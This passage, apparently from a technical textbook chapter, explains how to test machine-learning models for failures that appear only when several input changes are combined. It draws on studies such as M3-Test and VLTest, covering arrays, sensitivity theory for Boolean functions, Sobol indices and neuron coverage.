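In Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit, a candidate's name had more effect when the prompt described the company. Single-change pairs built on a prompt without that description would have missed much of this effect. A *combined test* changes two or more factors at once and can find such cases, but its failures are harder to trace to a cause.

### Testing every combination

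A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the chosen factors. Two factors that are each present or absent need four tests, like the four cells in Yates's table of pea yields. Three such factors need eight tests, which give estimates of three separate effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Every test contributes to every estimate. For example, the tester measures the average effect of blur by comparing the four tests with blur to the four without it.

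*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) used a large design of this kind, with 1,500 questions about photographs. Wan and Wang edited each photograph in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typos, neighbouring-key errors, errors typical of scanned text, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters), with four strengths of each edit. The resulting 20 versions of each picture and 20 of each question gave 40 single-channel tests, which changed only the picture or only the words, and 400 combined tests, which changed both.

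The combined tests reused the edited pictures and questions from the single-channel tests. If a model failed a combined test after passing both matching single-channel tests, the blur can't have hidden the answer, because the model had already answered correctly from the same blurred picture. The text operators did not change negations, numbers, directions or question words, and two annotators agreed that all 300 edited questions in a sample kept their meaning.

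In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question contained scanning errors, but answered "Brown" with both edits. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and in all 40 single-channel tests.

| Model | Questions that passed | Failed at least one combined test | Share of combined runs that failed |
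|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

The last two columns differ so much because each question has 400 chances to fail. Qwen2.5-VL's 540 questions had 216,000 combined runs, of which 1,111 failed. Those failures involved 155 questions (28.7%), which failed an average of about seven of their 400 runs. The same number of failures would have affected about 87% of the questions if spread at random, and only three questions if concentrated as much as possible.

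The 0.51% estimates how often a random combination from this collection would break a question that had passed the single-channel tests. The 28.7% is the share of these questions that failed at least one combined test, and it averages only 16.4% with three kinds of picture edit and three kinds of text edit instead of five of each. The study ran ten times as many combined tests as single-channel ones and had no control with a further 400 single-channel tests, so new typos or new noise alone might also have broken some of these questions. The models have only 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the rates may differ for larger ones.

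### Checking the failures

For the two Qwen models, Wan and Wang re-ran every failed combined test once, along with an equal number of passed tests on the same questions.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests that failed again | 998 of 1,111 (89.8%) | 993 of 1,098 (90.4%) |
| Passed tests that now failed | 3 of 1,111 (0.3%) | 7 of 1,098 (0.6%) |
| Affected questions that still failed a test | 151 of 155 | 161 of 170 |

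Noise therefore explains few of the recorded failures. Some of the 10% that disappeared may have done so because the batch size changed from four or six requests to one in the re-run. But the check couldn't find newly affected questions. A flip rate of 0.3% would produce about one new failure in 400 tests. The rate is probably lower for questions that had never failed, but a second run of all 400 tests might still add some of them to the list.

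Another language model, Qwen3-4B, graded most of the answers, so Wan and Wang also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one combined test. They judged 57 of them (80%) valid. Removing the other 20% of such questions would lower the share of affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL only from 28.7% to about 27%. This review can't rule out repeated grading errors on questions that failed more than one combined test. Qwen3-4B gave the same verdicts when it graded the original answers again, so if it wrongly rejected a synonym once, it would probably reject it every time the tested model used it.

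### Joint failures and interactions

A model can answer correctly after either of two changes alone but wrongly after both, even if the changes do not interact. Suppose a model's *margin*, the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, is 1.0 on the original input. If blur and typos each lower the margin by 0.6, either one alone leaves it at 0.4, but both together lower it to −0.2, and the model answers wrongly.

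| | Original question | Question with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Blurred picture | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The model passes both single-channel tests because the margin stays above zero. Making both changes lowers the margin by 1.2, exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is zero. The answer still flips because the total drop takes the margin below zero. A tester who recorded only right and wrong answers might mistake this failure for an interaction, since it appears only when the changes are combined. The tester could have predicted it by recording the margins in the two single-channel tests.

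Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, used this reasoning to classify joint failures. For each one, they calculated

predicted margin = margin with edited picture + margin with edited text − original margin

They call a joint failure an interaction failure if the predicted margin is positive, meaning that the model would have passed if the separate effects had added up. Only 16.5% of the joint failures for which they had scores were of this kind. They call the other 83.5% "additive" failures, but their effects didn't necessarily add up exactly. If the bottom-right margin in the table were −2.0 instead of −0.2, the failure would still count as additive, despite an interaction of −1.8.

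These comparisons need all four inputs to match except for the changes being tested. Duan and colleagues edited pictures with an image generator, which could introduce flaws of its own. To account for these, they used a redrawn version of the original picture in the two tests without a picture edit. A vision–language model also checked that all four inputs had the same correct answer and that the model under test had failed only on the combined one. This check rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures.

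Wan and Wang's results record whether each answer was right but not the margin, so they can't show how many of the failures were interactions. An additive failure matters as much as an interaction to someone deciding whether to use the model. The distinction matters more to a developer, who could prevent many additive failures by making the model more robust to either change alone.

### Covering arrays

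Testers who can't run every combination can use a *covering array*, a smaller set of tests that includes every combination of values for each pair of factors, or for each group of some larger size. The four tests below cover all the pairs for three factors.

| Test | Blur | Typos | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

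Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. One-at-a-time testing would also take four tests but would never combine two changes. The saving over a full factorial design grows with the number of factors. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives an array of 13 tests that covers every three-way combination of ten yes-or-no factors, while a full factorial design would need 1,024.

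An array is good for detecting failures but poor for identifying their causes. If test 4 fails, the cause could be the blur, the typos or both together, and the tester has to test each change separately to find out. The array above also has no test that combines all three changes, so it would miss a failure that requires all three.

The evidence for covering arrays comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. They found no failure that needed more than six conditions at once. Among 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to analyse, tests of all pairs of settings could have found 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide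 from NIST, the American standards institute, calls this pattern of failures needing only a few conditions the interaction rule.

If the rule holds for a program, testers need to try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A device with 20 settings and ten values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. But a single test contains 4,845 groups of four settings, so according to Kuhn and colleagues about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four. They warn that nobody can know in advance how many conditions a program's faults will require. Their counts also include only failures that someone noticed, and a fault that needs many conditions at once is less likely to appear.

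A neural network may not follow the same rule. A typical fault in ordinary software depends on an explicit condition, such as NIST's example "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", and any test that meets the condition triggers the fault. A network has no such explicit condition for blur and typos. Blur and a typo together may change its answer to one question but not another, or only when the typo falls on a particular word.

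Wan and Wang compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests. The table gives the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Tests chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Those that most often broke the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Testing the strongest changes first revealed more affected questions than any of the 64 arrays did. The arrays treated the kind and strength of each edit as separate factors, four in all. Each array therefore included blur with typos and blur at full strength, but only 25 of the 400 complete combinations. A failure that occurs only with the strongest blur and third-strength typos depends on all four factors, so a pairwise array can easily miss it. Many of the tests in the arrays also used weak edits, which rarely caused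 failures.

Testing combinations only at maximum strength still missed many failures. Of the questions that passed the original, all 40 single-channel tests and the 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed another combination. After running the 100 combinations in which both edits had the same strength, those rates were 8.1% and 7.0%. Passing the strongest version of an edit didn't guarantee passing a weaker version, partly because stronger edits did not include the weaker ones. The operators made each strength separately, so typos could land on different words, and a brightness edit could lighten the picture at one strength and darken it at another.

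Using other models' failures worked best, but it requires a record of those failures. Building one from scratch took about 327,000 to 420,000 queries, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for screening and testing 300 questions on a new model. The method is therefore practical mainly for organisations that test one model after another with the same suite.

### Predicting untested combinations

A tester can also run the simpler tests and estimate the rest. Arif and colleagues do this in TESTIFAI, the framework mentioned at the start. Suppose there are three kinds of image edit, each with five strengths plus "none". The number of tests depends on how many edits are active:

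| Active edits | Calculation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 × 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 × 5 × 5 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 × 5 × 5 | 125 |

If the edits act independently, the tester can predict the last 125 results from the 15 single changes. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pictures after one edit, 80% after another and 70% after a third. The predicted accuracy with all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. To check whether independence is plausible, the framework compares the 75 two-edit results with such predictions:

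χ² = Σ (observed accuracy − predicted accuracy)² / [predicted accuracy × (1 − predicted accuracy) / *N*]

*N* is the number of pictures in each test, and a large total is evidence against independence.

One weakness of the product is that it assumes the model gets every unedited picture right. The object detector in the study was only 82.2% accurate before any edits, so the formula would predict 0.822³, or 55.5%, for three edits that had no effect. One fix is to divide each accuracy by the original accuracy, multiply the results together, and then multiply by the original accuracy.

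The other weakness is that the same pictures may be vulnerable to several edits. If the three edits break 10%, 20% and 30% of pictures, and no picture fails only in combination, accuracy with all three can be anywhere from 40%, if the sets don't overlap, to 70%, if they overlap completely. Multiplying the accuracies gives 50.4%, but a different result doesn't prove that the edits interact on any individual picture. The result that counts as "no interaction" also depends on the scale, since adding the losses gives 40% instead.

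Arif and colleagues make their main predictions with a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees, rather than with the product. The forest predicts a result from the strengths of the edits, and they train it on the results of all tests with up to two edits. They tried it on four image tasks and one language task. They had also run every combination for these tasks, so they could compare the predictions with the true accuracies.

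Over 90% of the errors were no larger than 10 percentage points, but this count includes the 91 tests used for training. A fairer check is the group of 27 unseen tests in which all three edits were at strength three or higher out of five. The error in this group's average accuracy reached 10.9 points on one task, above the "less than 7%" in the paper's abstract. A random forest is likely to predict these tests poorly. It averages training results, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest of them, but three severe edits together may well produce one.

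Skipping the 125 three-edit tests saves 58% of the work. The framework can also stop a test early once its accuracy estimate settles, which raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the image tasks. The potential saving is larger with four kinds of edit, because 171 of the 1,296 combinations have two or fewer active edits. However, the method estimates average accuracy, so it could predict a combination's accuracy correctly and still miss many failures of the kind that Wan and Wang found.

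### Searching for realistic failures

The combinations that lower accuracy most are often the least informative, because people may not be able to recognise a picture with four severe edits either. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for combinations that lower accuracy a lot but keep the inputs similar to the originals.

These two aims conflict, so there is usually no single best combination. Suppose combination A lowers accuracy by 30 points with a similarity of 0.8, B lowers it by 25 points with a similarity of 0.7, and C lowers it by 40 points with a similarity of 0.6. A is better than B on both measures, so the tester can discard B. A and C are each better on one measure, so neither rules out the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of combinations for which no other combination is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

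The search starts by testing 110 random combinations. It mixes and alters their strengths to produce new combinations, then keeps those that come closest to the front, favoring ones unlike the others it has kept. The researchers tried it on four tasks involving images, text and programming, each with 1,296 combinations. They had already tested every combination, so they knew the true fronts, which contained 12 to 30 combinations.

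Combining changes did not always produce the most useful tests. On the image task, nine of the 27 combinations on the front had only one active edit when the similarity measure compared each picture with its original. When the measure compared the whole edited collection with the whole original collection, only four had one active edit and 14 had three. The choice of similarity measure therefore affects which combinations seem worth testing.

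The search found the whole front up to 2.15 times as fast as the other searches that found it. But it had to test between 36% and 89% of all combinations to do so, so in the worst case it skipped only 11% of them. On a measure of how early each method found the front, it came first in three of eight comparisons, and simpler searches did better in the other five. The researchers had also tuned its settings on the same four tasks, which may have inflated its results.

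### Interactions between words

The same arithmetic can measure how words work together inside one prompt. Each word becomes a factor with two values, present or *masked*, meaning replaced by a placeholder. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, define the interaction of a set of words *S* as

I(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S*′|) *v*(*S*′), summed over every subset *S*′ of *S*

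Here |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and *v*(*S*′) is the model's score for the right answer when only the words in *S*′ are visible. The score is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of that answer. For two words, the formula has four terms:

I = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. Suppose the score for "beginner" is −3.0 with both words masked, −2.5 with only "green" visible, −2.6 with only "hand" visible and 1.0 with both visible. The interaction is 1.0 + 2.5 + 2.6 − 3.0 = 3.1. "Green" alone adds 0.5 and "hand" alone adds 0.4, so most of the 4.0 rise comes from having them together. The same formula gives the interaction of −28.2 calculated earlier for Yates's pea yields.

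Adding up all the interactions reproduces the model's score for every masked version of the prompt. This is true of any set of scores, so it isn't evidence that the model reasons through such interactions. A more informative result is that the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions were enough to reproduce the scores closely.

Qin and colleagues applied the measure to 50 open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions and small changes in format, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". When the change flipped a model's answer, about half of the important interactions switched from supporting the right answer to opposing it, or the reverse. Fewer than 7% kept the same direction and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions reversed or changed by more than a factor of two. In one question, the interaction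 among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, while the one between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed.

An answer can therefore stay the same while the interactions that make up its score change greatly. These changes aren't failures in themselves, because a fall in one interaction can cancel a rise in another. They might be an early sign of fragility, since models with less stable interactions also tended to give less consistent answers.

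The researchers also found that interactions among many words were the least stable, but this may be partly due to the formula. An interaction of two words combines four scores, while one of ten words combines 1,024. If a change in format shifted each score slightly and independently, a two-word interaction would typically shift twice as much as a single score, and a ten-word interaction 32 times as much.

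## What passing single-change tests can prove

In M3-Test, questions that had passed all 40 single-channel tests could still fail when the picture and the text were edited together. Single-change tests can rule out such failures only if the tester runs them from enough different starting points.

### A combination is a chain of single changes

A set of inputs is *connected* if a tester can get from any member to any other by making one change at a time without leaving the set. If no single change between members of a connected set alters the model's answer, then the model gives the same answer to every member. To prove this, take any two members and a chain of single changes between them:

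x₀ → x₁ → x₂ → … → x_k

The network gives the same answer for x₁ as for x₀, the same answer for x₂ as for x₁, and so on up to x_k, so the *k* changes together can't alter the answer either.

So if a combination of changes alters the answer, at least one step in every chain of single changes leading to it must also alter the answer. Suppose a model answers correctly when only the picture is blurred and when only the question contains typos, but incorrectly when both changes are made. Adding the typos after blurring the picture then changes the answer from right to wrong. The inputs before and after adding the typos are a single-change pair, but a test suite that applies every change to an unedited input doesn't include this pair because the picture is already blurred.

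Checking every such pair takes a lot of computation. Ten edits, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations and 5,120 single-change pairs, of which only ten start from the unedited input. The tester could check only 1,023 pairs that link all the combinations, but would still have to run every combination. Certificates avoid those runs by using a proof instead of tests.

The chain must also stay inside the set. "The key is rusty" and "The keys are rusty" do not form a connected set under one-word changes, because changing only the noun or only the verb makes the sentence ungrammatical. Adding "The key looked rusty" and "The keys looked rusty" connects them.

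The argument fails if the tests tolerate small changes. CheckList's invariance tests, for example, allowed changes in probability of 0.1 or less, so a model's probability for "positive" could fall from 0.95 to 0.05 in ten steps of 0.09 without the model failing a test. The argument also doesn't show that the shared answer is right. A series of one-word changes can connect sentences with very different meanings, so a model whose answer never changed would be excessively invariant.

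A weaker guarantee takes much less testing. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use a standard bound for inputs made of yes-or-no factors. If someone takes a random combination of the factors and then flips each factor with probability *p*,

P(the answer changes) ≤ *p* × *I*

where *I* is the sum, over all factors, of the probability that flipping that factor alone changes the answer. The proof makes the flips one after another. Each intermediate input is itself a random combination, so the chance that a step changes the answer is *p* times the chance for that single flip, and the total can't exceed the sum of these chances.

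A tester can estimate *I* from a sample of single flips, each starting from a random combination of the factors. Suppose there are 20 factors and a random single flip changes the answer 1% of the time. Then *I* is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, and flipping each factor with 10% probability changes the answer at most 2% of the time. Flips that all start from the unedited version don't give an estimate of *I*, because that version is only one of about a million combinations.

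### The tested input and the worst input

Computer scientists study the same problem with *Boolean functions*, which take a string of *n* bits (zeros and ones) and return 0 or 1. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, uses these two measures:

- The *sensitivity* of a function *f* at an input *x*, written s(*f*, *x*), is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped alone.
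- The *block sensitivity*, bs(*f*, *x*), is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping any one whole group changes the answer.

The sensitivity s(*f*) and block sensitivity bs(*f*) of the function are the largest values over all inputs. A group can be a single bit, so block sensitivity is never lower than sensitivity.

The function AND returns 1 only if all its bits are 1. The table gives both measures for AND of ten bits.

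| Input | Number of inputs | Sensitivity | Block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ones | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine ones | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight ones or fewer | 1,013 | 0 | 1 |

The AND of ten bits is one only when every bit is one. When all the bits are zero, no single flip changes the answer, but flipping all ten does. The same is true of AND with any other number of bits above one. A tester who picked one of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs at random would have about a 99% chance of finding that no single flip changed the answer.

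An input that passes every single-flip test can also have many separate ways to fail. For example, suppose a function takes 100 bits, arranged in ten rows of ten, with each row divided into five neighbouring pairs. It returns 1 if, in at least one row, both bits of one pair are 1 and the other eight bits are 0. If all 100 bits are 0, no single flip changes the answer, but flipping both bits of any of the 50 pairs does. The function's sensitivity, which is the largest number of single flips that change the answer for any one input, is only 10. Its block sensitivity is 50, half the square of its sensitivity. Huang credits Rubinstein with the first function that had this relationship.

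For almost 30 years, nobody knew whether the gap could be much larger. Huang settled the question with a theorem about cubes. The 2ⁿ inputs are the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, and flipping one bit moves along an edge. He proved that if a set contains more than half of the corners, at least one corner in the set has at least √*n* neighbours in it. On an ordinary cube, you can choose four corners with no neighbours among them, but any five include one with at least two neighbours among the other four.

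In the proof, each pair of neighbouring corners is assigned 1 or −1, and every other pair is assigned 0. With the right choice of signs, these numbers form a matrix *A* with *A*² = *nI*, where *I* here is the identity matrix. Half of its eigenvalues are therefore √*n* and half are −√*n*. Keeping only the rows and columns for more than half of the corners leaves a matrix with an eigenvalue of at least √*n*. No eigenvalue of this smaller matrix can exceed the largest number of non-zero entries in a row, which is the largest number of neighbours any kept corner has among the kept corners.

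Earlier work by Gotsman and Linial connects this theorem to the *degree* of a function, the largest number of bits multiplied together when the function is written as a polynomial. AND of ten bits is x₁x₂…x₁₀, so its degree is 10. Huang's theorem implies that the degree is at most the square of the sensitivity. Other researchers had already shown that block sensitivity is at most the square of the degree, so

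bs(*f*) ≤ deg(*f*)² ≤ s(*f*)⁴

If some input has 10,000 non-overlapping groups of bits and flipping any one group changes the answer, there must be an input at which at least ten single-bit flips each change the answer. The fourth power in this bound may be higher than necessary, since the largest gap known between the two counts when Huang wrote was roughly quadratic.

Even with the theorem, passing a test suite is not a guarantee, because s(*f*) is the sensitivity at the most sensitive input, and tests at chosen inputs give only a lower bound on it. For example, a tester who measured AND only at all zeros would find a sensitivity of 0 and might conclude that no combination matters. But AND is most sensitive at all ones, the input farthest from the one tested.

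### How much of the space the tests reach

Many factors, such as brightness or the strength of a blur, vary continuously. Saltelli and Annoni's geometric argument against one-at-a-time testing, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), treats the possible settings of *n* such factors as a cube with sides of length 1. The tester starts at the centre and moves one factor at a time by up to ½ in either direction. Every tested point lies inside or on the ball that just touches the cube's faces. For an even number of factors, the share of the cube inside the ball is

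π^(*n*/2) / (2ⁿ × (*n*/2)!)

A similar formula covers odd numbers.

| Factors | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

With ten factors, the corners are more than three times as far from the centre as any tested point. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) adds that even 0.25% overstates how much of the space is explored, because the tests follow ten lines through the ball and miss the space between them. The paper makes an exception for models known to be linear, where the separate effects add up.

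Volume alone can't measure how informative a test is, because any finite number of points fills 0% of the cube, even if they are spread evenly. Saltelli (2016) therefore overstates the geometric result when it compares leaving the other 99.75% unexplored to "a state of total blindness". What a tester can infer about untested points depends on how the model behaves between the tested ones.

The volume also doesn't measure how many real inputs lie outside the ball, because real data isn't spread evenly through the cube. If ten independent factors follow bell curves around the centre, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than 99% of inputs fall inside the ball. But factors often change together, as when a photograph taken at night is dark, noisy and blurred. If all ten moved equally far from the centre, the input would leave the ball once each had gone 32% of the way to its limit.

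For a suite of text or image edits, counting combinations is more direct. With ten kinds of edit, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths, one-at-a-time tests cover 51 of about 60 million combinations. Most of the others may never occur in use, so the tester also needs to know which ones do.

### Single changes from many starting points

Testers can keep the convenience of single changes without making them all from one base input. The statistician Max Morris had published a method for this in 1991, well before the geometric argument. It works as follows:

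1. Choose a random combination of factor settings and run the model.
2. Change one factor and run the model again.
3. Keep that change, change another factor, and continue until every factor has changed once.
4. Repeat the process from several other random combinations.

Each step gives an *elementary effect*, the change in output divided by the size of the change in the factor:

effect of factor *i* = [*f*(*x* with factor *i* increased by Δ) − *f*(*x*)] / Δ

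With *n* factors and *r* starting combinations, the method takes *r*(*n* + 1) runs. The tester then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each factor's effects. A large standard deviation means the effect depends on where the change starts, because the factor interacts with others or because its own effect is nonlinear.

XOR returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Changing the first bit from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if the second bit is 0 and lowers it by 1 if the second bit is 1. The mean effect is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the mean alone would make the bit seem irrelevant. A later version of Morris's method avoids this by averaging the absolute values of the effects, which gives 1. Saltelli and colleagues count Morris's method as global, although it changes one factor at a time, because it does so at many points in the input space.

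To follow Morris, the tester would give each question in the test suite a random combination of edits, then add, remove or alter one edit. Using many different questions isn't enough, because if they all start unedited, every test begins from the same combination of edits.

The method can still miss rare combinations. For the AND of ten bits, testing from ten random starting points takes 110 runs but has only about a 10% chance of revealing any effect, because one of the chains has to include the input with ten ones.

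### Measuring each factor's share

*Sobol indices* measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each factor. Suppose the factors *X*₁ to *X*ₙ vary independently and *Y* is the output. The indices for factor *i* are

first-order index = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

total index = E[Var(*Y* | all factors except *Xᵢ*)] / Var(*Y*)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the tester fixed factor *i*. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the tester fixed all the other factors, so it includes every interaction involving factor *i*.

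The XOR of two fair bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is ¼. Knowing the first bit leaves the average output at ½, so that bit's first-order index is 0. Knowing only the second bit leaves the full variance of ¼, all of it due to the first bit, so the first bit's total index is 1. The second bit has the same two indices.

| Function of two fair bits | Variance of output | First-order index of each bit | Total index of each bit |
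|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 3/16 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first-order indices of AND add up to 2/3, and the interaction accounts for the other third of the variance. In XOR, the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

Single-change pairs can measure total indices. For fair bits and a yes-or-no output,

total index of bit *i* = P(flipping bit *i* changes the answer) / (4 × Var(*Y*))

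For AND, flipping one bit changes the answer half the time, so the formula gives ½ ÷ ¾, or 2/3. That probability is an average over all inputs, so the tester again has to start from random combinations. Starting only from all zeros would give 0 for both bits.

### A pair for every condition

*Modified condition/decision coverage* is an aviation testing rule based on single-change pairs. Guidance for aircraft software applies it to programs where a fault would be most dangerous. A *decision* is a true-or-false expression that determines what the program does, and its *conditions* are the separate parts of that expression. For each condition, the tester must find two tests in which only that condition changes and the decision's result changes too.

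Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give the example

(*a* > 3 or *b* = 0) and *c* ≠ 4

Four tests are enough.

| Test | *a* > 3 | *b* = 0 | *c* ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 show that the condition on *a* matters, tests 3 and 4 do the same for *b*, and tests 1 and 4 for *c*.

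These pairs prove that each condition can change the result, but not that the program handles every combination correctly. Suppose the programmer wrote XOR instead of "or", so that the first part is true only if exactly one of its two conditions is true. The faulty program still passes all four tests, because it fails only when all three conditions are true, and no test covers that combination.

A neural network has no such list of conditions to test. Its code performs the same kinds of multiplication and addition for every input, and what it has learned is in the weights. Sun and colleagues therefore treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. In the networks they describe, a neuron calculates a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive or zero if it is negative. Their closest equivalent to the aviation rule, *sign–sign coverage*, looks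 for two inputs with these properties:

- One chosen neuron switches between a negative and a non-negative sum.
- No other neuron in its layer switches.
- A chosen neuron in the next layer does switch.

Three other versions of the rule accept a large change in a neuron's value in place of one or both switches.

The adaptation is looser than the original because a neuron's output can change a lot without the neuron switching. Sun and colleagues illustrate sign–sign coverage with a small network and the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1).

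| First-layer neuron | Sum for (0.1, 0) | Sum for (0, −1) | Weight to the next neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −7 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1 | 1 |

Only neuron 1 switches, and the next neuron's sum goes from 0.8 to −14, so the pair counts as evidence that neuron 1 affects the next neuron. But the −14 comes entirely from neuron 2, whose output rises from 0 to 2. If only neuron 1 had changed, the next neuron's sum would have gone from 0.8 to 0, which doesn't count as a switch.

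The researchers tested ten small digit classifiers, each at least 97% accurate. Their tests reached sign–sign coverage of 87% to 100%, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. Coverage was 100% on two networks, where 9% and 12% of the pairs were adversarial. Full coverage therefore shows how thoroughly the tests exercised a network, but the network can still be fragile. For larger networks, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applies the rule to groups of neurons instead of individual ones.

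### Why transformers tend to ignore single changes

A network's design can also affect how many single changes alter its answers. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, when both fitted the same training data perfectly.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They use *average sensitivity*, the mean of s(*f*, *x*) over all inputs. This mean equals the sum *I* in the bound for random flips. The table compares three functions.

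| Function | What it returns | Average sensitivity for *n* bits | For 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | *n* | 100 |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are ones | Proportional to √*n* | About 8 |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 | 1 |

A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so one bit in a long input tends to have little influence. To calculate PARITY, the network has to amplify the influence of every bit. It can do this through layer normalisation, which divides a token's activations by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is tiny, a small difference becomes a large one. But a slight change in the weights will usually increase the standard deviation, which removes most of the amplification.

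Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For outputs between −1 and 1, they prove that in the limit of long inputs

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / (2*n*) − a small term

The small term shrinks as the network gets wider. For PARITY, the lower limit stays near ½ however little the weights move. The weights that calculate PARITY are therefore isolated among settings that calculate other functions, and the researchers argue that training has trouble finding them. For MAJORITY and FIRST, the lower limit falls to zero, so the theorem predicts no such difficulty.

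In transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose with input length for PARITY. It was far lower for the less sensitive functions and barely rose. In another experiment, transformers were trained on part of the 1,024 possible inputs of random ten-bit functions. When the models filled in the missing answers, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the model records the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. The theorem covers only transformers that read the whole input at once and return a single value, not those that generate text from left to right. It also describes only the possible settings of the weights, not the training process.

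A function with low average sensitivity can still be highly sensitive at some inputs. In MAJORITY with 100 bits, an input with 50 ones has a sensitivity of 50, because flipping any of the zeros changes the answer. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore study how sensitivity varies across inputs. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs where no single flip changes the output. A random Boolean function has such an input only about 63% of the time.

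A tester who started from one of these inputs would see every single-flip test pass, as with AND at all zeros, and would learn nothing about combinations of flips. The proof applies to random weights and very long inputs, but the researchers found the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. Their theorem also implies that almost no setting of the weights calculates FIRST correctly at every length, although transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how a trained model behaves on inputs of ordinary size.

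The same bias can be harmful when the right answer depends on small details. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits but kept the labels from the clean inputs. The models learned some functions well, including parity of a few chosen bits. On random functions of a few bits, they typically came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed to learn the true function. The researchers say this is partly because the best predictor for noisy data is usually less sensitive than the true function.

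The AND of three bits shows how this can happen. If each bit has a 25% chance of being flipped, even a noisy input of 111 came from a clean input of 111 only 0.75³, or 42%, of the time. The best prediction is therefore always 0, and a model that learned this rule would be a constant classifier.
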